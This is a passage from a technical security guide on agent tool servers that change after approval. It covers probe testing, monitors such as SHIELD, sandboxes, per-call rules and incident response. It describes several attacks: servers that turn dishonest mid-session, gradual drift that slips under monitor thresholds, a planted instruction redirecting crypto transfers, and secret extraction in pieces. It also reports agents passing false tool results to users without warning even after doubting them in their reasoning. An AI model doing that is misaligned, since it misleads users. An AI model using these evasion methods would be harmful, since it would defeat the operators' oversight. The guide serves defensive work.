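The proof uses Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of random samples. It shows that the chance that an average of m distances is wrong by ε or more is at most 2e^(−2mε²). ProbeID can choose the wrong candidate only if at least one average is wrong by γ/2 or more. Setting ε to γ/2, multiplying the bound by the number of candidates and requiring the result to be below δ gives the formula.

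| Candidates | Margin γ | Probes per candidate | Calls in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 30 | 30 |
| 9 | 0.5 | 48 | 432 |
| 18 | 0.5 | 53 | 954 |
| 9 | 0.1 | 1,178 | 10,602 |

Doubling the number of candidates adds only five probes for each, but a small margin makes the test very expensive.

The guarantee holds only under these conditions:

- The trusted tool is among the candidates, and its reference is sound.
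- The tester draws the probes at random, and the margin holds for the inputs in the bank.
- Earlier probes do not affect the responses to later ones.
- The attacker fixes the imitation's behaviour before seeing which probes the tester has drawn.

The tester can't know the margin in advance, because it depends on what an attacker has changed. Sending 48 probes therefore doesn't guarantee 95% reliability against every imitation.

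Rechecking one installed tool is a different problem because there is no second candidate to compare it with. ProbeID accepts the tool if its average distance is no greater than its normal variation plus an allowance for sampling error. For a tool that always gives the same responses, the threshold is 0.06 with 512 probes but 0.51 with seven, so a replacement could get three of the seven responses completely wrong and still pass. The first row of the table gives the number of probes needed to reject a replacement with a margin of 0.5 at least 95% of the time.

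### Why the sample has to be secret

A dishonest operator could change a tool's behaviour for only a minority of inputs. If the operator leaves 90% of inputs alone and can't predict the probes, 16 random probes will all miss the change with probability 0.9^16, or about 19%. If the tester always sends the same 16 inputs and the operator has learned them, the probes will miss the change every time. Chen and colleagues found approximately the same results on a live tool that adds two numbers.

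A remote operator sees every probe that arrives and can gradually learn which probes are in the bank, so the tester should sometimes record new inputs while the tool is still trusted. The operator might also recognise a burst of odd requests as a test and run the honest code only for those. Sending a few probes at a time through an ordinary staff account would make this harder.

### Results on recorded responses

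Chen and colleagues first tested ProbeID on stored responses from real web tools. In each case, the program had to find the original tool among eight imitations that had the same description but returned altered values or left out a field. With at most 12 probes per candidate, ProbeID chose correctly in 95.6% of 450 cases. Programs that chose by description were right about 11% of the time, no better than chance. In all 20 cases that ProbeID missed, at least one imitation matched the original on every available probe.

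The 95.6% result is not a test of the guarantee, because ProbeID used a fixed set of probes and had to choose every time. When the researchers applied a threshold modelled on the theory to the same 450 cases, ProbeID made a choice in only 69, but all 69 choices were correct.

The imitations were also fairly easy to spot. In a related test with four imitations, ProbeID and exact comparison both scored 95.2%, and a method that compared only the type and length of each response scored 92.7%. ProbeID's more elaborate distance measure helps mainly when responses vary for harmless reasons. When the researchers gave each value a 20% chance of random alteration, exact comparison fell to 64.1% and ProbeID only to 92.7%. A statistical comparison adapted from *Model Equality Testing* did best, at 94.9%.

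### Results with a working agent

The next experiment tested whether probing protects an agent. Chen and colleagues gave an agent 16 tasks that used four servers for mathematics, unit conversion, medical calculation and scientific computing. They replaced these servers with altered versions that kept the same names and definitions. Afterwards they sent the agent's calls to the genuine servers to find out which results had been wrong. They counted a task as tainted if the agent received any wrong result.

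| Check before use | Wrong results | Tainted tasks | Calls refused | Probe calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93 | 15 of 16 | 0 | 0 |
| ProbeID's distance, up to 512 probes per tool | 20 | 9 of 16 | 102 | 126,428 |
| Exact comparison, up to 32 probes per tool | 22 | 8 of 16 | 84 | 8,412 |

The number of tainted tasks fell from 15 to nine in all three runs, and ProbeID refused no calls to the unaltered servers. Every task counted as a success on the benchmark's own score, with or without the altered tools, so an organisation that watched only this score would have missed the wrong results.

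Exact comparison needed far fewer probes because these tools normally return the same response every time. An altered unit conversion changed one field among several, so the distance was only 0.13 to 0.18 under ProbeID's measure, compared with 0.65 to 0.88 under exact comparison. The researchers chose the setting with fewer probes after seeing earlier results and ran it once, so the difference between eight and nine tainted tasks means little. Exact comparison still seems the better first choice for a calculator or converter.

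With exact comparison, all the remaining wrong results came from two tools whose changes no probe in the bank could detect. `determinant` works on a stored matrix, which the agent has to create first. The generated probes named matrices that didn't exist, so the genuine and altered servers returned the same error. `convert_batch` performs several conversions at once. The generator could produce only seven different inputs for it, and none used a conversion that the researchers had altered.

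Sending more probes from the same bank would not have helped with either tool. A tester could instead write a probe that creates a matrix before asking for its determinant, or take typical inputs from the agent's logs and remove any private data. Reading the recorded responses before relying on them also helps, because if they are nearly all error messages, the probes are testing very little.

Changes that affect few inputs are hard to detect even when the bank includes some of those inputs. In a further study of 38 read-only tools, the researchers altered the responses to about one input in 20. ProbeID's standard rule missed the change on 14 of 22 local tools with 512 probes. A stricter rule caught every case, but it also rejected every legitimate update that changed a response.

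### Eleven weeks of real tools

Chen and colleagues also measured how often real tools change by themselves. They recorded responses from 59 read-only tools on 16 public servers, then sent the same inputs eleven times over the next eleven weeks. They counted a change only if it exceeded the tool's normal variation at the start. Seven tools changed, although the recorded version number of every server stayed the same.

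| Tools | What changed | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| Three weather tools | Current conditions, forecast and air quality | New weather data |
| A tool that recommends AWS documentation | Its recommendations, from a distance of 0.10 after one day to 1.00 by day 55 | Probably the online service behind it, though the exact reason is unknown |
| Two file tools and one tool on a reference server | The wording of error messages | A reinstallation that brought in a different version of a library |

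The researchers found no evidence of malice in any of these changes. The packages in the last group had fixed versions, but one of their libraries could be any release within a range covering two major versions. Pinning that library as well would have prevented the change.

Seven of 59 is about 12%, but the sample was read-only servers that needed no account key, so the rate may differ for other tools. The researchers excluded three false changes produced by the test setup, including one that appeared after someone renamed a folder on the test machine.

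An exact comparison with up to 32 probes, applied to the last set of responses, rejected only three of the seven changed tools. Three of the four that passed had only one recorded probe, too few for the comparison to reject anything.

There is no agreed response to a change of this kind. The charter of the Model Context Protocol's Security Interest Group leaves open whether a behaviour change after approval is a versioning issue, a reason for re-approval or a security event. Since most mismatches are probably innocent, it is sensible to have a person compare the old and new responses, and to suspend the tool in the meantime if it can spend money or send data. If the change is legitimate, the reviewer has to record a new reference.

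### Testing a tool against its description

An organisation may have no record of how a tool behaved when it was trusted. *MCPShield* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that doesn't need one. A language model invents test inputs from the tool's definition, sends them to the server, and judges whether the responses fit the description.

The trial calls are much weaker as a test for rug pulls. Across 16 kinds of rug pull and six language models, they caught between 2% and 55% on their own, depending on the model. MCPShield also runs local servers in a sandbox and checks which files and network addresses they use, which caught another 35% to 58%. The whole system, which also periodically reviews past calls, stopped between 79% and 98% on average.

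The model that judges the responses also affects the number of false alarms. MCPShield rejected about 2% of harmless servers with GPT-4o mini but 29% with Qwen3-235B. MCPShield's trial calls carry a flag marking them as mock calls, so a hostile server that can read the flag could behave normally until the test ends.

### Where probing fails or costs too much

**Tools with side effects.** A probe is a real call, so testing a payment tool could move money. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) estimates from download figures that tools that change something outside the agent rose from 27% of use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. These tools include file editors and browser controls, which a tester can often run safely on a disposable machine.

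A disposable copy also makes it possible to test tools that remember earlier calls. Chen and colleagues tested a counter that goes up by one with each call. On a shared server, the genuine counter no longer matched its reference, so ProbeID always abstained. With a fresh copy for each test, ProbeID identified the genuine counter in all 30 trials. Only the operator of a remote server can provide such a copy, and a dishonest operator could run different code on it.

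Live data such as weather, prices and search results can change even when the tool doesn't. On the most variable weather tool, ProbeID's standard rule accepted a replacement that altered every response. A tester can sometimes request data that should stay the same, such as an invoice from a closed financial year, but this won't reveal a change that affects only new invoices.

If a tool charged one cent per call, a daily check with 48 probes would cost about $175 a year, plus the cost of recording the reference. In the agent experiment, recording the reference took 76,174 calls for 77 tools, and measuring their normal variation took as many again. Checking one weather tool with 96 probes took about four minutes, while 512 calls to a local tool took less than a second. A version of ProbeID that stops as soon as the result is clear detected completely altered local tools after an average of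 eight calls, which would make frequent checks more affordable.

ProbeID can miss a small error in a large response. If a tool returns 40 records and one field is wrong, ProbeID's distance can be as low as 0.002, well below its threshold. Exact comparison detects the error, but only if the rest of the response stays the same.

As with pinning, a tool that was already harmful when the reference was recorded will pass every later check. The tester should therefore record the reference from the exact version that passed the full review.

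Comparing a tool's responses can't reveal theft that leaves them unchanged. When postmark-mcp sent hidden copies of emails, for example, the agent still saw a working email tool, as Koi notes. A tester could have caught the copies by running the package with a test mail service and recording every recipient. For comparison, the tester would have needed a record from before the malicious release, which ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* dates to 17 September 2025. If a remote server copies data on the operator's own machines, the tester can't observe the copying at all. Watching the results of real calls, as *TrustShiftProbe* (Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues, 2026) does, removes the need for separate probes but can't reveal this kind of theft either.

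## Watching tool results for signs of a change

A client or gateway can also look for changes in the results of an agent's ordinary calls. It records a baseline of what a tool's results normally look like and flags later results that differ from it. Unlike deliberate probing, this works on tools with side effects.

Suppose `find_invoice` has always returned one invoice with four fields and an amount between €50 and €5,000. A result with an empty due date, 40 invoices or an amount of €900,000 would stand out, but a result of €410 for a €140 invoice would not, because €410 is within the usual range.

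Each baseline should belong to one server. Metere recommends storing it under the server's verified identity and the tool's name, because an impostor could otherwise inherit another server's history.

### A server that turns dishonest mid-session

*TrustShiftProbe*, from August 2026, tests what happens when a server returns unaltered results for several calls and then starts to alter them, while the tool definitions stay the same. The switch comes at a fixed call in some tasks and at a random one in others, and each session allows up to 15 calls.

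The researchers tested nine kinds of alteration in four domains (financial analysis, navigation, browser automation and code repositories), with ten tasks for each combination, or 360 in total. GPT-4o wrote the tasks and the true and false values that a program used to score the answers. An attack succeeded if the agent's final answer adopted the server's false value, and failed if the agent answered correctly or warned of the manipulation. The researchers excluded sessions in which the agent never received an altered result.

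Attacks succeeded in 69.5% of the remaining sessions. Among the six models, GPT-5 had the lowest attack success rate, at 60.2%, and GPT-4.1 had the highest, at 74.1%. The table shows averages across the models, with and without SHIELD, a monitor the researchers built as a defence. The researchers report averages for five of the attacks, and the figures for the other four are simple means of the models' rates.

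| What the server did after the honest phase | Success without SHIELD | Success with SHIELD |
|---|---|---|
| Returned empty results or timed out | 99% | 99% |
| Imitated a permission failure and left out restrictions on using the data | 94% | 40% |
| Left out safety details, such as a privacy notice | 91% | 43% |
| Returned real data about the wrong company, place or project | 91% | 74% |
| Reversed the meaning, for example from "pass" to "fail" | 88% | 38% |
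| Changed values gradually over several calls | 77% | 41% |
| Cut results short, as if another service had failed | 53% | 37% |
| Tried to collect secrets in small pieces over many calls | 24% | 12% |
| Tried to obtain secrets, such as SSH keys, in one step | 9% | 7% |

Corrupted data usually deceived the models, while attempts to extract secrets mostly failed. The researchers' explanation is that models treat data from a tool as fact but have learned in training to resist instructions hidden in it. The one clear exception was collecting secrets in small pieces, which worked on Claude Opus 4.8 in 54.8% of sessions but never on GPT-5.

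Agents can also leak data other than secrets. When the server removed a privacy notice or a restriction, the models usually passed on information they should have withheld, even without a suspicious instruction.

All the tasks involved reading data. None had the agent make a payment or merge code, so the study doesn't show how often a false result would lead to an irreversible action.

### Whether the honest phase disarms the agent

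*TrustShiftProbe* attributes the high success rate to the honest phase, which it says makes the agent less sceptical. The paper argues that a model would find the same manipulation much easier to refuse on the first call, but it reports no test of this. The right control would have been a server that is dishonest from the start, which the paper includes in its formal description. Without that control, the 69.5% may only show how often models believe false data.

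Other evidence makes that explanation plausible. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) altered tool results without an honest phase first. Across 14 models, agents repeated plausible false information in 68.0% of cases when it came from web search, 40.1% when it came from another model's summaries and 35.5% when it came from a program that runs calculations. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison with *TrustShiftProbe*, but agents can clearly be deceived without an honest phase.

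Yang and colleagues found that false tool results replaced the right answer in 56.4% of cases, even among search questions that the model had answered correctly without the tool. Some models questioned the result in their reasoning, and even stated the correct value, but gave the user the false one without a warning. A monitor therefore can't rely on the agent to report a suspect result.

An agent may still be more likely to do what a source asks if the source was honest earlier. Xu, Dong and colleagues tested this in *The Long Con on the Web* (2026), using fraudulent websites instead of MCP servers. Each site gave a coding agent between zero and five pieces of correct, checkable help before asking for a harmful action. The attack's success rate rose from 25.0% with no help to 85.7% with five pieces for OpenAI's Codex, and from 37.5% to 67.9% for another agent, ZCode. The help may also have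 made the final request look like a natural next step, so trust might not explain the whole increase. Nobody has yet shown the same effect for false data from a tool.

As with Deadbugz, the delay can hide an attack from an early reviewer, but it also lets a monitor use the results from before the attack as a baseline.

### How SHIELD checks each result

SHIELD sits between the agent and the server and builds its baseline from the early calls of each session. It doesn't need to know the correct answer. Each result goes through up to three tiers of checks:

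1. **Structure.** SHIELD looks for suspicious field names, empty results where earlier ones had content, and missing values in fields that the server had always filled. It also flags a result that leaves out the item the agent asked for. This takes less than 0.1 milliseconds.
2. **Statistics.** It compares numbers, fields, record counts and timing with the baseline. A number is suspicious if it lies too many interquartile ranges from earlier values. (The interquartile range is the width of the middle half of those values.)
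3. **Meaning.** A language model compares the result with an earlier honest one, the user's goal and the requested item, then rates it clean, suspicious or compromised.

If any tier raises a sufficiently serious flag, SHIELD blocks the result and sends the agent an error message instead.

With only its first two tiers running at a medium threshold, SHIELD reduced the overall attack success rate from 69.5% to 42.7%. This result doesn't show how much the language model would add. It may also somewhat overstate how well SHIELD works, because the researchers drew on their own list of attacks when they chose the suspicious field names.

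The benefit varied widely by domain. Attack success fell from 70.6% to 26.8% in browser automation and from 73.8% to 28.9% in financial analysis, but only from 70.0% to 64.7% with code repositories. Repository results are long and have many fields, so the baseline is noisier and an alteration can go unnoticed in more places.

SHIELD also did little against a server that returned real data about the wrong entity. If the agent asks for one company's share price and receives another's, the number is genuine and the format is correct. A client can check that the name in the result matches the name in the request, but a dishonest server can attach the requested name to the other company's data.

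When the server withheld data, SHIELD detected the problem but could not supply the missing data, so the attack still counted as a success. SHIELD is more useful in these cases than the score indicates, because the agent stops quickly, with the cause identified, instead of repeating the call until its budget runs out.

### False alarms at 200 calls a day

SHIELD wrongly flagged 7.7% of clean calls on average. For an organisation whose agents make 200 clean calls a day, that means

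```
200 × 0.077 = 15.4
```

or about 15 false alarms a day. The rate ranged from 1.0% to 15.5% across the nine groups of tasks, which would be anywhere from two to 31 a day.

Real attacks are presumably rare, so almost every alarm would be false. Even if a server returned one altered result every day and SHIELD always caught it, only about one alarm in 16 would be genuine. People who approve prompts without reading them would probably learn to ignore these alarms too.

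False alarms also interrupt legitimate work, because SHIELD blocks the flagged result. If false alarms occurred independently, a session of 15 clean calls would have a 70% chance of at least one (1 − 0.923^15). The agent might recover by repeating the call, but it might give up or answer without the data.

A higher threshold would produce fewer false alarms but miss more attacks. The researchers left other thresholds for future work, so an organisation would have to measure this trade-off on its own traffic. It could run the monitor for a few weeks without blocking anything, count the alarms for each tool, and then turn on blocking only for tools where a false result would do serious harm. For other tools, a person could review the flagged results once a day.

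### Changes too slow to notice

A monitor that keeps updating its baseline can gradually come to accept false results as normal. Suppose a tool reports an exchange rate of 1.100, and the monitor raises an alarm if a new rate differs by more than 0.030 from the average of the last ten. A dishonest server adds 0.002 to the rate at every call. The average follows the false values, so the difference never exceeds 0.011:

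| Calls since the change began | Reported rate | Average of the previous ten | Difference | Alarm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.120 | 1.109 | 0.011 | No |
| 50 | 1.200 | 1.189 | 0.011 | No |
| 100 | 1.300 | 1.289 | 0.011 | No |

After 100 calls, the rate is 18% too high, assuming the true rate has not changed. The monitor would have caught the same change immediately if the server had made it in one step.

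A fixed baseline from the time of approval would trigger an alarm at the 16th call. But it would also trigger one whenever the true rate moved that far, and an attacker could stop at 1.130 and keep the error there indefinitely. Using both kinds of baseline is safer than using either alone, though it causes more false alarms.

*TrustShiftProbe* acknowledges that a patient attacker could keep each step below SHIELD's threshold, but does not measure this. The gradual attack in its table had to take effect within 15 calls, so the fall from 77% to 41% is weak evidence about a change spread over months. Existing products offer little help. Shen and colleagues compared five MCP security products with their catalogue of threats and found that none covered certain threats in a category they call logic drift.

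The pattern of a change in a tool's results is a clue to its cause. Chen and colleagues describe a change in a package or its libraries as a single, lasting step, whereas the results of an online service may fluctuate or drift steadily from the reference. Steady drift can therefore be innocent, and a reviewer needs outside evidence to tell whether it is.

### MCPShield's periodic review

MCPShield, which Zhou and colleagues published in February 2026, adds a periodic review to the trial calls and sandbox described earlier. It treats the first five real calls as a baseline and has a language model review the server's behaviour after every three calls that follow.

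The reviewing model scores the change from 1 to 5, and MCPShield rejects the server if the score is high. The model can cite 11 kinds of evidence, such as a new network address, a shift in the output or access to a sensitive file. It is told that a change alone is not malicious. A high score requires a conflict with the tool's description or a risky side effect, which should reduce false alarms from ordinary updates.

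In one variant of the rug-pull test mentioned earlier, a weather server works normally and then switches to malicious code at a random point between the fifth and fifteenth call, while its definitions stay the same. Without MCPShield, every attack in the test succeeded.

| Model used by MCPShield | Rug pulls caught by the periodic review | Rug pulls caught by the whole system | Honest servers rejected |
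|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 1% | 91% | 2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 27% | 95% | 3% |
| Kimi K2 | 18% | 79% | 4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 18% | 98% | 19% |
| MiniMax M2 | 18% | 84% | 12% |
| Qwen3-235B | 25% | 92% | 29% |

The periodic review caught at most about a quarter of the attacks, partly because the earlier stages had already stopped most of them. With GPT-4o mini, the trial calls before first use accounted for 55%. This is odd if the servers were still harmless at that point, and may mean something else about them looked suspicious. If so, the test makes rug pulls seem easier to catch than they are.

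The tests of MCPShield and SHIELD are not comparable, even though MCPShield's totals look much better. MCPShield's sandbox can observe side effects on the user's machine, whereas *TrustShiftProbe* altered only the returned data. The false-alarm rates also differ, because MCPShield's counts rejected servers and SHIELD's counts flagged calls.

The choice between them depends partly on where the server runs. MCPShield's sandbox needs a local server, while SHIELD reads only the results and could monitor a remote one. MCPShield's review is also periodic, so up to three harmful calls could happen before the next review unless the sandbox blocks them. Even the sandbox would probably miss a theft like postmark-mcp's, because the hidden copies went out through the tool's usual email service.

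### When only a second source will do

A monitor can reject results that are impossible or unusual. If a false result is plausible and the client can't calculate the right answer itself, the only adequate check is a second source that the server can't influence. This applies to real data about the wrong entity, gradual changes, and new facts such as today's share price. A second source is also the only way to recover data that a server withholds.

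Telling an agent to double-check a tool's result is of little use unless it has another source, because the same server may return the same false data again. In *When Tools Silently Lie*, Tao and Yin (2026) altered the results of data-analysis tools and then gave agents another attempt. On 24 tasks, each run twice, the agents got all 48 answers right when the second attempt returned clean data and none right when it returned the same false data.

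Checking that several tools agree may not be enough either. In *When AI Investigators Cannot Trust Their Tools*, Zhang (2026) gave language models the verdicts of four programs that detect network attacks. When three of the four gave the same wrong verdict, a majority vote was never right and the models were right at most 13% of the time. Adding a check based on the raw network traffic, which the programs could not alter, raised accuracy to 80–88%.

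The check then has to be reliable. When Zhang put errors into the system's reference data, the system sometimes overruled four programs that were all correct. An organisation should measure how often its second source is wrong or out of date before letting it block anything.

For `find_invoice`, a suitable second source might be the company's own ledger or the supplier's original invoice. Another server that gets its data from the same accounting service would not be independent, even if a different company ran it.

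Checking every result this way may be too slow or expensive. An organisation that makes 200 calls a day could instead check a random one in 20, or about ten. If a server falsified 20 of the 200 results, the organisation would have a 64% chance of catching at least one (1 − 0.95^20). If it falsified only the bank details for one large payment, the chance would be 5%. Random checks therefore suit routine lookups, but every result that leads to a payment, a deletion or a medical decision needs to be checked.

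When no second source can confirm a suspicious tool's results, it may be better for the agent to work without the tool. *Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026) compared agents that received accurate, misleading or no information from their tools. Persistently misleading results could leave an agent worse off than no results, and telling it to be sceptical helped only modestly.

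## Limiting the damage and responding when a change gets through

An organisation that pins definitions, probes tools and monitors results will still miss some changes, especially in code that runs on someone else's machine. It can limit the harm in advance by setting restrictions on what a tool can reach and what an agent can do with it that still apply if the tool changes.

### Narrow credentials

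A server usually needs a credential, such as an access token, to use someone's mailbox or files, and that credential can grant too much access. According to the US National Security Agency's guidance *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), users of GitHub's MCP server gave it blanket access to their repositories, so a malicious or compromised tool could read private code and publish it in a public repository.

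*Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* (2026), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, recommends tokens that expire soon, carry only the necessary permissions and can't be used if stolen. Tokens with few permissions limit the harm from new server code, even on a remote server, because the service they give access to, such as a mailbox or file service, enforces the limit. They take more work to set up, and some tasks will fail for lack of a permission. They also can't control what an operator does with data the server has already received.

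As a further safeguard for remote servers, *ACLE-MCP* (2026) proposes allowing each call only if a fresh check confirms that the provider is still running the expected software.

### AgentBound: a sandbox with a list of permissions

Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2025), in *AgentBound*, designed a sandbox for local servers that works in three steps:

1. A file called a manifest lists the general permissions a server needs, such as reading files or using the network.
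2. When the server starts, the user narrows these permissions to particular folders and internet addresses.
3. The server runs in a container, an isolated environment that contains only the listed folders and settings. A firewall blocks all other addresses.

If `find_invoice` ran in this sandbox with access only to the accounting service, new code in the tool couldn't find SSH keys on the disk or upload invoices to an unlisted address.

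In tests with malicious servers, AgentBound's sandbox blocked all nine attacks that went beyond the servers' permissions, including a rug pull in which a weather tool's description changed after the third call. It missed attacks that stayed within those permissions. In one, the description of a clock tool included an instruction to redirect cryptocurrency transfers that the model made through another server. AgentBound confines the server but not the agent, so a changed description can still lead the agent to misuse other tools.

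The sandbox adds a few tenths of a second when a server starts and less than a millisecond to each operation. Getting the manifests right is a larger burden. A language model can draft them from source code, and the researchers report that 80.9% were correct, but they sent out 96 manifests and most developers did not reply, so this figure rests on only about 21 verdicts. In a separate check of 48 servers, 28 drafts exactly matched the manifests that people had written. Most of the errors were missing permissions, which would break a legitimate feature but wouldn't help an attacker.

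The Coalition for Secure AI warns against relying on containers as a strong security boundary and suggests adding stronger isolation. Bühler and colleagues acknowledge that a flaw in Docker, the container software they use, could let an attacker escape the container. AgentBound installs the server's package before it turns on the firewall, so a malicious installation script could presumably use the network. It also can't confine a remote server.

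### Progent: rules for each call

A client can also check the arguments of every call before sending it. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, describe a system of rules for this. In simplified form, two rules might be:

```
allow send_email   when to is "anna@example.com"
allow read_emails  when recent is at most 20
```

Progent applies any "forbid" rules first, then the "allow" rules, and blocks every call that matches neither. It gives the model the reason for each block, so the agent can try to finish the task another way.

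People can write Progent's rules, or a language model can derive them from the user's request and revise them as the agent learns more. A separate program, an SMT solver, compares each revision with the previous rules. Progent automatically accepts a revision that permits no new tool calls and asks for approval of any other. In the researchers' tests, 6% of revisions needed approval.

Progent cut the attack success rate on two benchmarks in which tool results contained malicious instructions. The rate fell from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, which simulates office, banking and travel tasks, and from 70.3% to 3.9% on ASB. Agents still completed about as many legitimate tasks as before. These results are fairly strong because the test setup approved every revision, as a careless user might. Hand-written rules reduced the rate on ASB to zero, although *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations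 of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that people easily make mistakes when writing them.

Neither benchmark tested approved tools that later changed. This matters because the model that writes Progent's rules also reads the tool definitions, which the researchers assume are trustworthy. A poisoned description could therefore influence the rules meant to contain it. An organisation can reduce this risk by giving that model only the approved definitions and by writing the most important rules by hand, since Progent lets fixed rules override generated ones.

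### What strict rules cost

Two newer studies suggest that rules on arguments can block a good deal of legitimate work. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (Shavit, 2026) applied generated rules to recorded AgentDojo runs of an older model, GPT-4o. The rules, which exempted lookups of the user's own data, cut the attack success rate from 45.7% to 4.3%, but they flagged at least one call in 27.6% of legitimate tasks and blocked a call outright in 8.8%.

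A simpler defence, in which a language model picks the tools for each task in advance, reached 6.5% in Shavit's comparison with no loss of legitimate work. But Progent reports that the same kind of filter reduced the number of completed tasks, so an organisation should test both approaches on its own work.

Liu (2026) tested three newer models in *From Tool Connection to Execution Control*. Without any attack, the agents succeeded in 68 of 69 sessions with no restrictions and in 60 of 68 with strict permissions for each call. None of the models attempted the attacker's goal in any of 209 sessions with malicious instructions, even when nothing would have blocked the attempt. Strict rules may therefore add less protection against injected text than they once did. They also don't prevent new server code from misusing a permitted call.

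### Confirming irreversible actions

A client can require a person to confirm actions such as payments and deletions. This can limit the damage from a changed tool description or a false result, because the person may notice a wrong recipient or amount. It does not protect against new server code that does something other than what the person confirmed.

In Liu's scripted tests, the results depended heavily on how a simulated operator answered prompts. When the operator approved every prompt, 11 of 18 attacks succeeded and 24 of 25 legitimate tasks finished. When the operator declined every high-risk prompt, three attacks succeeded, but only 14 legitimate tasks finished.

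A sensible approach is to require confirmation only for a few serious actions and make the rest reversible. For example, an agent can save emails as drafts instead of sending them, or move files to a recycle bin instead of deleting them. The Coalition for Secure AI suggests locking the client's settings so that ordinary users can't turn confirmation off.

### Keeping untrusted servers away from private data

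The NSA notes that the WhatsApp attack worked because one client was connected to both the malicious server and the trusted one. If an unfamiliar server runs only in sessions without private data, an attacker who changes its tool descriptions has little to steal. But the agent then can't use that server and the user's mailbox in the same task.

Liu tested automatic versions of this idea on real MCP servers. One barred a session from sending anything outside after it had read a secret. This stopped the leaks, but it also blocked an unrelated note and a legitimate private copy. Another gave the agent a reference to the secret instead of its text, and the agent could pass it only to approved destinations. This let unrelated work continue, but it failed if the agent already knew the secret. All the methods failed when the secret was unlabeled or mislabeled.

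### The limits of a sandbox for an email tool

An email tool has to read messages and contact a mail service, so its sandbox must allow both. The sandbox can't distinguish a legitimate message from a hidden copy like the ones postmark-mcp sent, so something else has to check the recipients.

Progent would check only the recipients in the agent's call, and a malicious server can add another afterwards. To stop this, the mail service or a gateway in front of it must check each outgoing message.

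| Change to the email server | Sandbox | Recipient rule in the client | Recipient rule for outgoing mail |
|---|---|---|---|
| New description tells the model to copy in a stranger | Missed | Blocked | Blocked |
| New code adds a hidden copy | Missed | Missed | Blocked |
| New code uploads messages to an unlisted address | Blocked | Missed | Missed |
| New code searches the disk for SSH keys | Blocked | Missed | Missed |
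| New code alters messages before the agent reads them | Missed | Missed | Missed |

If the sandbox lets the server contact the mail service directly, new code could log in to an attacker's account there and bypass the company's rule. Letting the server reach only the company's own gateway is safer.

A fixed list of recipients would block email to new customers. The company could allow replies to anyone who has written to it, and ask a person before sending to any other address. Even then, the tool could leak private text to a permitted recipient. In Liu's tests, permissions for each call stopped writes to forbidden files but did not stop a secret from being copied to a permitted one.

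An organisation will probably have to combine these measures itself. *MCP-DPT* (Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues, 2026) found that existing defences concentrate on the tool and leave gaps in the client application, the network connection and the software supply chain.

### Where official guidance differs

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly by six government agencies from five countries, advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks without sensitive data. An agent that reads customers' email would arguably go against this advice, however well the organisation confined it. The Coalition for Secure AI sets no such limit and relies more on technical controls, such as signed code and hardware that shields a server from its operator.

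They also differ in their emphasis on human approval. The agencies recommend making it mandatory for decisions, while the Coalition warns that safety shouldn't depend only on users, who tire of frequent prompts.

The NSA recommends running servers locally where possible. The Coalition cautions that a local server usually has the user's own privileges, which may be too risky for sensitive work. A sandboxed server on a separate company machine would address both concerns.

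For a list of threats to plan against, the six agencies refer readers to the security organisation OWASP and its GenAI Security Project.

### Responding to a harmful change

The six agencies advise organisations to develop and test a response procedure in advance. For a changed tool, it could have seven steps:

1. **Suspend the tool for everyone**, together with the server's other tools. If a local server may have run malicious code, disconnect the machine from the network but don't erase it.
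2. **Preserve the evidence.** Save the approved definition and its pin, the current definition, the package files, and the logs from the client and any outside services. The operator may soon restore the old version or delete the package.
3. **Find the last point known to be good.** This is the latest check that could have detected this particular change. If the server's code changed, a matching definition proves nothing.
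4. **Revoke every credential the tool held or could have read.** Suspending the tool stops the agent's calls, but a remote operator can keep using a stored token. If the earlier steps will take more than a few minutes, do this first.
5. **Work out what was exposed** between the last good point and the revocation. Include the data that agents sent, everything the credentials could reach, and any decisions based on the tool's results.
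6. **Tell those affected**, and warn the registry or directory that lists the server. Data protection law may set a deadline. In the EU, organisations normally have 72 hours to report a breach of personal data to the regulator.
7. **Review the tool again before restoring it**, with new credentials and a new approval. An organisation can return a local server to the last reviewed package, but only the operator can restore a remote server's old code.

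The NSA points out that MCP doesn't specify how to revoke tokens, so administrators should find out in advance how each service does it. It also reports that many MCP products keep few logs or none. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends recording which tool an agent called, with which arguments and in response to which prompt. The Australian Signals Directorate says agents should have no write access to these logs. Recording the hash of the tool's definition with each call also helps.

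### An invented incident

Suppose a company's agents call `send_email` 40 times each working day, spread evenly between 09:00 and 17:00. The tool belongs to a remote server that sends messages through the company's account with a mail provider. Every Monday, an administrator sends a test message and checks its recipients in the provider's log.

| Time in October 2026 | Event | Calls since the previous row |
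|---|---|---|
| Monday 5, 08:00 | The test message has one recipient | – |
| Wednesday 7, 13:00 | The operator's new code starts adding a hidden copy | 100 |
| Monday 12, 08:00 | The test can't reach the server, so the result is "unknown" | 100 |
| Monday 19, 08:00 | The test message has two recipients | 200 |
| Monday 19, 08:10 | The administrator suspends the server's tools | 0 |
| Monday 19, 08:20 | The administrator saves the definitions and logs, then revokes the token | 0 |

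The last known good point is 5 October, because the test on 12 October failed to run, so the company must start by treating all 400 calls as suspect. The provider's log then shows an extra recipient on 300 messages, beginning on the afternoon of 7 October. The other 100 remain suspect because the server received their text too and could have copied it on the operator's own machines.

The token also allowed the server to read a support mailbox with 6,000 messages. If the provider keeps no record of who read them, the company has to assume the operator could have copied them all, even if no agent ever asked to read one. A token that allowed only sending would have avoided this.

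A daily test would have revealed the change at 08:00 on 8 October, after 20 copied messages instead of 300. A rule restricting who could receive outgoing messages could have blocked the first copy.
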